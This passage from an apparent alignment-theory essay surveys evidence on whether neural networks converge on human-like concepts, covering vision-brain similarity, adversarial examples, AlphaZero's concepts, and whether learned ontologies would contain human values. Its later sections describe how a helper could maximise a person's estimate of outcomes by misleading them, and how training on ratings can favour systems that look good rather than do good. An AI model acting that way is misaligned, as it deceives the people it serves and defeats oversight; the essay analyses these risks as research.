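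Most dimensions were specific to one network and had little to do with the brain. The few that nearly all the networks shared were also the most brain-like. Hardly any dimension was brain-like without being widely shared, so the resemblance to the brain can't depend much on a particular architecture or task. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, but these were much less brain-like. A post on the LessWrong forum, *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, calls the study some of the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

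The dimensions that networks share most widely are also the most brain-like, which is good evidence that brain-like features are not accidents of one design. But the shared part is small. Chen and Bonner could reduce a network to its five most widely shared dimensions without lowering its overall similarity score with the brain, so a high score is weak evidence about the rest of what the network represents. Most of the networks had also learned from similar photographs, which could explain some of what they share. In a preliminary test of four networks trained on different kinds of photographs, including faces and places, the shared dimensions were still the most brain-like, but people had taken all of those photographs too.

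Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision models and asked people what the images that scored highest on a dimension had in common. People found no theme in 78% of the dimensions least shared across models, compared with 4% of the most shared. The shared dimensions were mostly about meaning, such as being an animal or food.

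Models with more widely shared dimensions were better at predicting both neural activity in monkeys' visual cortex and people's odd-one-out choices, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.76. But the more widely shared half of a model's dimensions matched only 42% of people's choices on average, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% expected by chance. Larger or more accurate models did not have more widely shared dimensions, which is some evidence against the claim that networks converge as they improve.

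The task did make a difference in one controlled comparison of 25 networks with the same architecture and training images. Those that recognised objects or scenes learned the most widely shared dimensions, and one that removed noise from images learned the least shared. Even a network trained on natural images therefore needs a task for which the common features are relevant in order to learn them, and people choose most of the tasks used to train vision models.

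### Do larger models become more brain-like?

In the 2010s, networks that recognised objects more accurately usually also predicted activity better in the inferior temporal cortex, a region of the primate brain involved in recognising objects. By 2023, that trend had reversed. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, compared 135 networks with recordings from two monkeys and found that the more accurate networks predicted the recordings less well. In a highly accurate network, the units that best matched the monkeys' neurons responded strongly to the background, while the neurons responded to faces, other objects and cues associated with faces.

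Each monkey had seen only 14 images, but Linsley and colleagues found the same trend in three public datasets. They also trained networks to rely on the parts of images that people found informative, and these networks predicted the neurons' responses better than any of the standard ones did. The standard networks' failure was therefore probably due more to their training than to their architecture.

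Later studies found that scale helps, but with diminishing returns. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions. The networks' similarity to neural activity levelled off at about 0.48, where 1 is the highest possible score. Their similarity to primates' behaviour, measured by comparing which objects the networks and primates confused with one another, kept improving. The fitted curve approaches a perfect behavioural match, but halving the remaining gap would take about 100,000 times as much computation.

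Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, found that increasing model size still brought modest gains in DINOv3, a newer family of vision models. Average correlation with brain scans rose from 0.096 to 0.107 as models grew from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. They also trained identical networks on 10 million ordinary photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. The type of image affected how brain-like the networks became, and the highest scores came from large models trained on many ordinary photographs. This fits the view that learners share concepts when they sample the same part of the world, since satellites and microscopes record the same physical reality but at scales that human eyes don't see.

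The evidence from language models is mixed. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-scan studies and concluded that they support convergence between models and brains overall. Several found that larger models predict brain activity better. But when one study they describe compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width, the larger models' advantage shrank or even reversed. Width can therefore inflate similarity to brains, much as it inflates similarity between networks. Another study found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a developing child, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions.

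### How good is the match?

Current models often draw the boundaries between categories of familiar objects where people do. The best vision classifiers agree with the majority of people about these boundaries more often than individual people do. Clusters from language models match human categories less closely.

Models rank things only partly the way people do. They reproduce many of people's similarity judgements, especially when researchers ask them directly or train them on human choices. But they can also rank a cage above an animal on what seems to be an "animal" dimension. Brain recordings give only indirect evidence of how well the rankings match.

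There is much less evidence about whether concepts match under search. Mahner and colleagues used an image generator to search for pictures that scored as high as possible on the dimensions of the network VGG-16. The pictures fitted the labels people had given those dimensions. But the generator had learned to produce realistic images, so the search was unlikely to reach the strange patterns on which a network and a person might disagree most. The results looked convincing even though a direct comparison with people had shown that the dimensions differed from human ones on ordinary photographs.

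## Features that models use and people lack

Searching beyond realistic pictures soon turns up images on which networks and people disagree completely. Some of these disagreements come from alien features, which are variables that a model relies on but that people cannot perceive or have no concept for. If pressure to compress always led to human concepts, there would be no alien features, so it matters where they come from.

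### Patterns too faint to see

An adversarial example is a picture altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network mislabels it. Researchers described the effect in 2013 and mostly treated it as a glitch. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued instead that many of these alterations exploit patterns that do predict the label.

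They define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to a picture $x$, scaled so that its average is zero. Let the label $y$ be +1 for an apple and −1 for a toaster. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that $E[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robust if it still tends to agree after an adversary has made the most damaging change $\delta$ from some set $\Delta$ of small changes:

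$$E\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A feature can be useful without being robust. Suppose that photographs have 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and that each pixel varies independently by about 0.1 from one photograph to the next. In photographs of apples, each pixel also tends to be 0.01 brighter or darker than average, following a fixed speckled pattern. In photographs of toasters, the pattern is reversed. The pattern is too faint for people to see, but a network can detect it by averaging every pixel's difference from its usual brightness, with the sign flipped for pixels that are darker in the apple pattern. Averaging cuts the random variation to about 0.001, a tenth of the signal, so the network can tell apples from toasters almost without error. An adversary who shifts every pixel by 0.02 against the pattern makes the network label nearly every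 apple a toaster.

To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look mislabelled. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, chose another class at random, such as cat, and altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it a cat. They then added it to the training set as a cat, although any person would still call it a dog. They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In a second version, they gave every photograph of one class the same new class. If every dog became a cat, for example, a network that relied on the visible shape of a dog would learn the wrong label.

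| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. A little visible information may have leaked into the random version, but in the fixed version visible information could only lower the score. The networks must therefore have learned to recognise ordinary cats from the faint alterations, so photographs of real cats must contain the same patterns.

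This is a problem for the simplest argument from compression. The patterns carry real information about the label, so an information bottleneck with the label as its relevance variable would encode them. Ordinary training doesn't include a distortion measure that treats two nearly identical photographs as the same picture, as people do. Different networks have also converged on these patterns, even though people lack them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on pictures altered using a single network, a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from those pictures tended to be more vulnerable to attacks designed for the ResNet-50.

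Some adversarial examples, however, are plain errors. Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that do not transfer between networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the faint patterns count as useful features. The mislabelled training sets show that the patterns help to sort photographs into named classes, but not that they would help a model with a different task.

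Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suggested that part of the difference between people and classifiers comes from how eyes work. A person sees an object in a stream of slightly shifted and blurred views, because the eyes keep moving and vision is sharp only at the centre of gaze. A classifier usually gets one sharp, still picture. They therefore gave a classifier four versions of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. They also combined predictions from several of the classifier's layers, because an attack that makes the final layer label a dog as a car has little effect on most of the earlier layers.

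The results looked like a big step towards human-like vision. Under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, the best version trained without attacked pictures still labelled about 72% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and about 48% on the harder CIFAR-100. A little training on attacked pictures raised these figures to about 78% and 51%. The attacks also produced changes that made sense to people. Kulveit cites this work in support of the convergent abstraction hypothesis.

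Most of the robustness disappeared under better-designed attacks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the classifier's randomness and how it combined layers made its scores so erratic that standard attacks got stuck. They averaged out the randomness, designed their attacks on a version with a simpler combination rule, and then tested the resulting pictures on the original. With the publicly released code, accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Some of the alterations still looked meaningful, including one that made the classifier label a picture of the sea as an apple, but others did not.

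A search that starts from a blank picture and can change anything may produce something cat-like, even though a search limited to small changes to a photograph of a dog still finds an image that the model gets wrong. Sensible results from one kind of search therefore don't show that the model's concept matches the human one under other kinds.

A network's reliance on the faint patterns seems to depend more on which errors training penalises than on how eye-like its input is. Giving a network more eye-like input changed what its errors looked like but left it easy to attack. Adversarial training requires a network to label altered pictures correctly, which penalises it for treating nearly identical pictures differently. Networks trained this way have resisted attacks much better, although the best earlier model of this kind in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's comparison still failed on about a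 quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network can also give the right output for every input without containing anything like human concepts. One example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that calculated each pixel's colour from its coordinates and distance from the centre. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from 15 at a time, and the site produced variations by altering the networks behind those pictures. Over many generations, one line of pictures turned into a skull.

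In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues used gradient descent to train a second network to draw the same skull. The two drawings look identical. Each input is a point in the picture, so plotting a neuron's output at every point gives a picture of what that neuron computes. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and distinct neurons correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures are a disorderly patchwork, with no symmetry until the output layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing one in the trained network only distorts the drawing.

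Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the same thing separately in several places, and entangled because things that should vary independently change together. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce such representations in large models too. The bred network is close to what they call a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent regularities separate.

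The trained network is a poor compressor, because it stores both halves of the skull when one half and a rule of symmetry would be nearly enough. The training loss doesn't penalize this redundancy, because it measures errors in the drawing and not $L(H)$, the length of the hypothesis. Kumar and colleagues add that compression alone would not be enough, since the shortest description of one skull might have no separate part for the jaw. This fits the theory of condensation, in which separate concepts are useful to a system that must answer many different questions. A network that draws one fixed skull has no such need, since it never has to move the jaw.

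The two networks are not entirely comparable. People chose the ancestors of the bred skull, and people like symmetry, so human taste helped to organise that network. The other network received every possible input during training, so a rule that also worked on new inputs would not have improved its performance. Still, Kumar and colleagues found the same disorder in networks with standard neurons, and when they examined combinations of neurons instead of single ones.

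The evidence from larger models is mostly indirect. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have learned one general method of addition, or enough separate methods to cover the common cases. Researchers who looked inside a network trained on moves from the board game Othello found that it encoded the state of the board, but computed it with many narrow rules about particular squares.

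A unified representation can help a network keep its existing abilities when it is retrained. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, built networks by hand that compute $|x|$ as $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$, and trained others with the same architecture on examples. They then repeatedly retrained both kinds to lower the slope from 1 to 0.25 and raise it again, using only positive values of $x$. The hand-built networks stayed much more accurate for negative values, as long as the slope changed in small steps. In a similar test, the bred skull kept its shape through 30 rounds of retraining on the mouth, while a skull trained by gradient descent gradually lost its shape.

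Extra training does not always erase the differences between networks. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes pairs of networks that had different training histories and then received the same further training. Both histories led to about 98.5% accuracy, but the internal representations still differed, and the networks in each pair disagreed on 2.7% of predictions. Networks with those accuracies can disagree on at most about 2.9% of predictions, so the pairs hardly ever made the same mistake.

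### Addition by rotation

A network can also have well-organised internals that work nothing like a person's usual method. The standard example is addition modulo a prime number, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network that had learned modular addition and found that it used trigonometry.

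The network treats each number as an angle. Modulo 7, one step is 360°/7, or about 51.4°, so 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. The network represents these angles by their sines and cosines, and combines them using the identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and its counterpart for sines. Here the cosine of the total is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the sine is 0.97. Together they specify an angle of 102.9°, which is two steps round the circle. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the network then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

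$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

With $k = 1$, the correct answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.62, and the rest score below zero. This margin is too small for a larger prime. Modulo 97, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network therefore repeats the calculation with several values of $k$, which move the numbers round the circle at different speeds, and adds the scores. In the small example, the correct answer's scores for $k$ = 1, 2 and 3 add up to 3, and every other answer's add up to −0.5.

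Few people would choose to add this way, but the method is not deeply alien. A mathematician would recognise it as Fourier analysis, and anyone who adds hours by turning the hand of a clock does something similar.

 

The network's task explains much of the difference. A person who adds 5 and 4 modulo 7 gets 9, sees that this is more than 6, and subtracts 7. The network never has to compare sizes or count objects, so it can treat the numbers as positions on a circle. Language models have to use numbers in many more ways, and their methods can be messier. Kumar and colleagues cite a finding that Claude added 36 and 59 partly with the rough rule "around 40 + around 50 is around 92".

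### AlphaZero's chess concepts

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Nothing in its training rewarded human-like play, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's internal activity. This is unusually clean evidence of convergence between people and AlphaZero, which have very different architectures but the same goal of winning at chess.

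AlphaZero also plays far better than any person, so it may have concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts and taught some to four grandmasters. According to the study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the researchers searched for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that correspond to plans, meaning deliberate sequences of moves. They kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if a second AI system without the concept could learn and use it.

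The grandmasters first tried to solve chess positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves. All four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

Four players are too few to show how large a gain to expect, and comparing them with their own earlier results can't distinguish learning a concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style. A more important limitation is that the grandmasters saw only concepts that the second AI system could learn, so the study shows that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar knowledge is teachable, but not how much. These concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero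 differs from people partly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position.

### Unnamed features in language models

Alien features are harder to count in language models. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things because networks can represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. A neuron that looks alien may therefore respond to a mixture of ordinary concepts. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) argues that superposition can hide similarities between representations.

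Sparse autoencoders can separate such mixtures, but they reproduce a network's activity imperfectly. A feature that nobody can name might be a concept people lack, a fragment of a familiar one, or a by-product of the autoencoder. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a kind of autoencoder that finds faithful and stable units in a wide range of pretrained networks. Stable units would make it easier to count the features that have no human counterpart, but there seems to be no reliable count yet for current language models.

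Researchers' methods may also make models look more human than they are. Schut and colleagues object that interpretability research has mostly tried to fit what machines know into what people already know. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods designed to produce sensible-looking explanations can hide features that a model uses.

### Causes, and what people can learn

| Case | Most likely cause | Can people learn the feature? |
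|---|---|---|
| Faint patterns in photographs | A task that doesn't penalise sensitivity to tiny changes, and perhaps different senses | Not by eye, but they can measure it |
| The trained skull network | Training method and a single fixed task | There may be no single concept to learn |
| Addition by rotation | A narrow task | Yes, with school trigonometry |
| AlphaZero's new plans | Greater ability | Some of them, at least if they are grandmasters |
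| Unnamed features in language models | Unknown | Unknown |

Different senses are the most obvious reason for minds to have different concepts. Koepke and colleagues mention ticks, which sense thermal gradients, and bats, which sense echoes. But people can have concepts of things they can't sense. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, yet physicists understand it well because they have instruments that detect it and a theory that connects it to visible light. There is no comparable theory for the faint patterns in photographs, so people can calculate them but can't use them to think about cats.

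Whether people can learn a feature affects what counts as a match with human concepts, because human concepts change. Grandmasters who learn a plan from AlphaZero, for example, gain a new concept. A model is therefore weaker evidence against convergence if people could learn its concepts with effort than if they could never use them.

### Would better compression remove them?

Some features that models use and people lack may be failures of compression that more data or better training would remove. The best candidates are in the trained skull network. Kumar and colleagues consider, but do not test, what might happen if a network had to draw two skulls, then eight, then trillions. At some point it might learn that skulls are symmetric, or it might just accumulate more fragments.

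A network trained on modular arithmetic can switch from memorising answers to using a general rule. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but answers new ones correctly only much later. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, studied this with division modulo 97, training on half of the 9,312 possible problems. Storing those 4,656 answers separately would take about 31,000 bits, whereas a short rule generates them all.

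Sheppard and colleagues directly pressured the network to make its internal activity compressible. A second network learned to reconstruct that activity from a two-number summary, and training penalised the first network for whatever the second could not reconstruct. The median network took 98,000 steps to master the unseen problems with only a standard penalty on large weights. Adding the compression pressure reduced this to between 8,000 and 48,000 steps, depending on the version, although each step required more computation. The same kind of pressure also made the internals of networks that drew a Picbreeder butterfly more regular, though not from every random starting point, and the drawings lost some detail. Pressure to compress can also hinder learning. Without the penalty on weights, one version mastered the division problems in only one run out of eight.

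Spare capacity seems to make representations less unified. The more neurons Lehman and Stanley added to the bred networks, the more the networks forgot during retraining. This counts against Huh and colleagues' suggestion that simplicity bias grows with network size, though such small networks are weak evidence about large ones.

Better compression is unlikely to remove the other alien features. The faint patterns in photographs contain information about the labels, and more photographs of the same kind would only confirm that they are useful. AlphaZero's new concepts come from playing chess better than people do, so further improvement could add more of them. In modular addition, rotation is a compact general rule, so a network that uses it has already compressed the task.

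Even a fully unified representation may not match the human one. Lehman and Stanley point out that between −1 and 1, the function $|x|$ is identical to part of a repeating triangle wave. If one network learned $|x|$ and another learned the wave, each would fit the data with a single simple rule, and they would agree on every example in that range. But at $x = 2$, the first would give 2 and the second 0.

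## Would a converged ontology contain human values?

Whether a network has learned $|x|$ or a triangle wave matters little. It would matter far more if a network agreed with people about what is good in every familiar case but disagreed in a new one. Whether a model's concepts include human values depends partly on what "human values" means.

### Four things a model might contain

Suppose Maya has promised to take her son apple picking on Saturday, and her manager offers her double pay to work that day. To follow this story, a model needs concepts of the things people care about, such as the boy, the promise, the money and the boy's disappointment. It might also predict approval, meaning what Maya, her sister or a stranger would say about each choice. Both differ from the values Maya would hold on reflection, if she knew all the relevant facts and had as long as she liked to think. The model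 might or might not have a compact variable for any of these, meaning a quantity that is easy to locate inside it and that its builders could tell a system to maximise.

A model could represent promises and disappointment as well as a good novelist does and still have no variable that ranks outcomes from worse to better. Even a model with such a variable would not necessarily act on it. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that people have concepts of complete egoism and complete altruism, but their instincts make them neither complete egoists nor complete altruists.

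### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth argues that a system trained mainly to predict the world might acquire human values without special effort. But a physicist with unlimited computing power could predict whether Maya goes to the orchard by simulating every molecule in her body. That simulation would contain her values only in the way her body does, and nobody would know where to find them in it.

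Real systems don't have enough compute to run such simulations, so they need summaries, and what a person wants is a very good one. A model that represents Maya's desire to catch the 8:15 train can predict that she will walk fast, cut conversations short and take another street if roadworks block hers. Storing that desire takes fewer bits than storing each of these behaviours separately. A good compressor of human behaviour should therefore have variables for what people want.

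Wentworth thinks these variables may also be easy to find. Networks trained only to predict often have one neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that responds to trees, even though trees evolved as messily as human drives did. He expects people to have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. The builders could then train the system further on human judgements of what is good. These judgements reflect people's values imperfectly, but a system that already has a simple variable for human values could score well just by using it.

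In the essay, Wentworth estimates a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems will have a simple variable for human values and, if they do, a 10–20% chance that further training will latch on to it. The chance of both is therefore 7–14%. Wentworth's overall estimate is about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

He later explained that most readers had misunderstood the 70%. It covered both the natural abstraction hypothesis and the claim that the inputs to human values, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He has since raised it to at least 85%. He is much less sure that values themselves are natural abstractions, because they vary across cultures far more than the concept of a tree does. The high estimate is therefore about the objects people care about, and a system could have concepts for all of those objects without any variable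 for how much each one matters.

### What compression might leave out

To predict what someone will do, a model needs to represent what that particular person wants, whether the person is Maya or a burglar. This task doesn't require the model to combine everyone's wants into a single measure of what is good.

A compressor also keeps a distinction only as far as it saves bits. Suppose knowing whether a writer uses British or American spelling saves half a bit in every conversation. Knowing whether a patient freely agreed to an irreversible operation might save 3 bits when the question comes up, but if that happens in one conversation out of 100,000, the average saving is only 0.00003 bits per conversation. A small model should learn spelling first. Over a billion conversations, though, the distinction about consent would save 30,000 bits, probably more than the number needed to describe it,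 so a large model should learn it too. Scale helps with rare cases, but not with cases that never occur in the data. If nobody has ever copied a mind and deleted the copy an hour later, compression will not force a model to share our view of whether that is wrong.

Reflective values have a similar problem, because the data come from people who haven't finished reflecting. One reviewer of *Alignment By Default* said they could not recognise an ideal philosopher's values even from ten examples. The same reviewer thought that a model could easily learn the ordinary meaning of "human values" from text, but that this meaning is full of contradictions. A system that maximised it might produce many displays of virtue and do little to improve the world.

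Values may, however, have enough structure for a model to work out the missing parts. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx points out that people care about much more than they can show through their actions, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. The paper argues that the structure of human values makes this easier. If a few general concerns explain most of the particular ones, a model can learn the general ones from common cases and apply them in rare cases. Text also records people changing their minds, and a model that predicts which arguments will persuade someone has learned something about how people reflect.

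All this assumes that the system has to predict people. AlphaZero didn't, so a variable for promises would not have helped it. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), a debate with Gabriel Alfour, the AI safety researcher known as davidad says that between 2016 and 2023 he took AlphaZero as strong evidence that strategic ability can develop without moral ability. He still thinks it can, but now believes that in practice the most efficient way to develop strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts. That is plausible for systems trained on human text, but a system that learned mainly from physics simulations or from games against itself could develop strategic ability in another way.

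### Telling wants from mistakes

Maya's behaviour doesn't reveal her wants directly, because she sometimes makes mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) therefore divide an explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function $R$ specifies how much the person wants each outcome, and a planner $p$ turns those wants into actions, with whatever biases the person has. They ask whether one can find the right division by preferring simple explanations.

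Suppose Maya chooses an apple over a doughnut when she is rested, and the doughnut when she is tired. Each row of the table predicts this behaviour perfectly.

| What Maya wants | How she chooses | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| Apples | Correctly when rested, wrongly when tired | Hide the doughnuts in the evening |
| Doughnuts | Wrongly when rested, correctly when tired | Hide the apples in the morning |
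| Apples when rested, doughnuts when tired | Always correctly | Leave her alone |
| Doughnuts when rested, apples when tired | Always wrongly | Reverse every choice she makes |
| Nothing | By a fixed rule | Anything |

Most people would favour the explanation that Maya wants apples and gives in when tired. The explanation that she wants doughnuts reverses the reward function and the planner, so the reversals cancel out. With only two extra minus signs, it is almost exactly as simple. It isn't always absurd, since some people eat apples only to please their doctors.

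The explanations on which Maya is always right, always wrong or indifferent are about as simple as any explanation can be. Let $\pi$ be Maya's behaviour in every situation, and let $K$ again stand for the length of the shortest program. Anyone who knows $p$ and $R$ can compute $\pi$, so for every explanation that fits,

$$K(p,R) \ge K(\pi) - c,$$

where $c$ is the length of a short, fixed program. But a program can also build each of these three explanations from $\pi$ with a short, fixed set of instructions, so none of them is much longer than $K(\pi)$.

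A sensible explanation is probably more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. To separate wants from mistakes, an explanation would have to specify the size of this effect for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and may change their answers after hearing an argument or when the questions come in a different order. Armstrong and Mindermann present this extra complexity as a conjecture and support it mostly with informal arguments, but their point about the minus signs is much harder to dispute.

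These results already assume perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every situation, so more observation would not help. Without any assumption about the planner, every reward function is compatible with that knowledge. So whatever an assistant does, it falls short of the best outcome under some compatible reward function by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Critics object that this argument would make Occam's razor useless everywhere. One could also write a physical theory backwards and add a rule that reverses its predictions, yet physicists still choose sensible theories. But a physicist who used the reversed theory would still build a bridge that stands up, since only the predictions matter. A helper, by contrast, acts on the reward function alone, without the planner that cancels its errors. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes predicting what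 people do from working out their preferences in order to satisfy them.

A model trained on human text has an advantage that the theorem doesn't cover. People constantly write things like "I shouldn't have eaten that doughnut", and a model can predict those sentences most easily if it learns how people ordinarily tell wants from mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree in such judgements, and infer that people must share "normative assumptions" that don't follow from observation alone. A model could learn these assumptions as facts about people. The theorem still implies that someone has to decide to trust them, because Maya's regret is itself behaviour, which a perverse planner could also explain. Compression could put the sensible division between wants and mistakes into a model's ontology, but favouring simplicity would not be enough to make it the goal.

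### What people value and what they approve of

Suppose a model has a million variables, and one of them tracks what people value. Picking out that variable takes about 20 bits. The builders train the model on people's ratings of outcomes, but people misrate 2% of the outcomes, perhaps because a dirty kitchen looks clean when it is tidy. A variable that predicts the ratings exactly takes 50 more bits to specify, because it has to include these errors.

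The minimum description length principle favors the value variable at first because it is shorter. But encoding its exceptions takes an average of 0.14 bits per rating, so the approval variable gives a shorter total description after about 350 ratings. The model should then switch from representing what people value to representing what they approve of, and more data of the same kind will strengthen the case for the approval variable.

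Noisier data could keep the value variable ahead for longer. If the raters also give random wrong answers 20% of the time, this noise partly hides their systematic errors. The value variable's extra code length falls to about 0.023 bits per rating, and it stays ahead for about 2,100 ratings. But the model then needs at least 80 ratings to pick out the value variable, compared with about 23 without the noise. *Alignment By Default* relies on a similar window, where the data are good enough to identify human values but too noisy to reveal how people produced the ratings. Wentworth warns that this window may not exist.

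It does not exist if approval is simpler to represent than value. That seems quite likely, because people express approval all the time, but nobody observes what they would value after ideal reflection. Alfour makes a related point in the *Dialogue*, that language models can understand what we think is good more easily than what is good. Builders could test many objectives and keep the systems that seem to behave well, but this also selects for systems that look good to people. Wentworth expects this to be the most common way for his proposal to fail, even when no system intends to deceive anyone.

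### Pointing at things in someone else's model

Asking people about outcomes raises another difficulty, even if they answer honestly and never misjudge what they see. *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One of those worlds has a genocide under way in a remote country, but few of the pictures show any sign of it. The person ranks that world highly and marks down only the worlds where mass graves appear in the news, so the AI learns that people prefer genocides that go unreported.

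The error is to treat a person's estimate of how good a world is as the thing the person cares about. Let $Z$ stand for the latent variables in someone's model of the world, such as whether distant strangers are happy, and let $u(Z)$ be how much the person values each possibility. Someone who reasons perfectly will choose the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$E_{\text{person}}[\,u(Z) \mid a\,].$$

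A helper can maximise this expectation by misleading the person. People would rather it maximised $u(Z)$ itself, but $Z$ is part of the person's model. The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in the helper's model, correspond to $Z$. When the task is to match one system's concepts with another's, researchers also call it ontology identification.

Watching the person's choices is not enough, because many people care about the happiness of strangers they will never affect, and we can't infer from their choices how much they care. Having the person rank the AI's possible actions, instead of pictures of worlds, doesn't solve the problem either. People can't foresee most of the consequences, and an action may not fit their concepts at all, just as proposals for genetic engineering would not have fit a medieval farmer's.

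Some human concepts refer to nothing in the world. If Maya wants her grandmother's ghost to be happy and ghosts don't exist, a helper that uses Maya's model will predict the world badly, while a helper that uses a better model will have no variable for the ghost's happiness. The problem can remain even if Maya and the helper both predict very well, because two good models can use different latent variables.

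The problem is probably easier for most everyday objects. Trees all over the world share a pattern, and even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. Where a concept is a natural latent and the models make the same predictions, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that a translation exists, though it may be hard to find. This is why Wentworth's confidence about the inputs to values matters, even if he is right to doubt that values themselves are natural. For concepts like the ghost, a helper could use whichever model people would say tracks what they care about, once they understood that model. Maya might decide that she really wanted the family to remember her grandmother. But the helper would have to predict what Maya would agree to, and her answer might depend on how the helper explained the facts.

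### Complex and fragile values

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that human value is complex, meaning that no short formula captures it, and fragile, meaning that leaving out one part could ruin the rest. In a well-known example, a system that understands everything people value except their dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

Wentworth has a good reply about complexity. A full definition of a tree would also be enormous, but a network can learn one from data. The relevant quantity is then the information needed to identify a variable the network already has, which was only 20 bits in the example with a million variables. Another reviewer of *Alignment By Default* thinks learning theory could make this argument rigorous, since a system that has learned to predict the world should need fewer labelled examples of human values. The reviewer adds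 that the system will still need some examples, and a correct account of how they relate to what people value.

This doesn't answer the argument about fragility. People already seek variety, so nearly every good life in the data includes some, and a variable that left variety out might pass every test on ordinary lives. The error would appear only when a system searched for the best possible life. A follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* similarly argues from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people optimise for it, that an approximation to human values has to be very close before it is safe to optimise. Even a perfect model of human judgement would lead a search towards options that look good to people but may not be good.

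But a system that noticed its own mistakes about what is good might correct them. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, davidad thinks some models are already "in basin", close enough to good values that further reflection will more likely than not make them beneficial. If so, small errors would be less dangerous, provided that reflection leads different minds towards the same conception of good.

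### Natural, convergent or plural?

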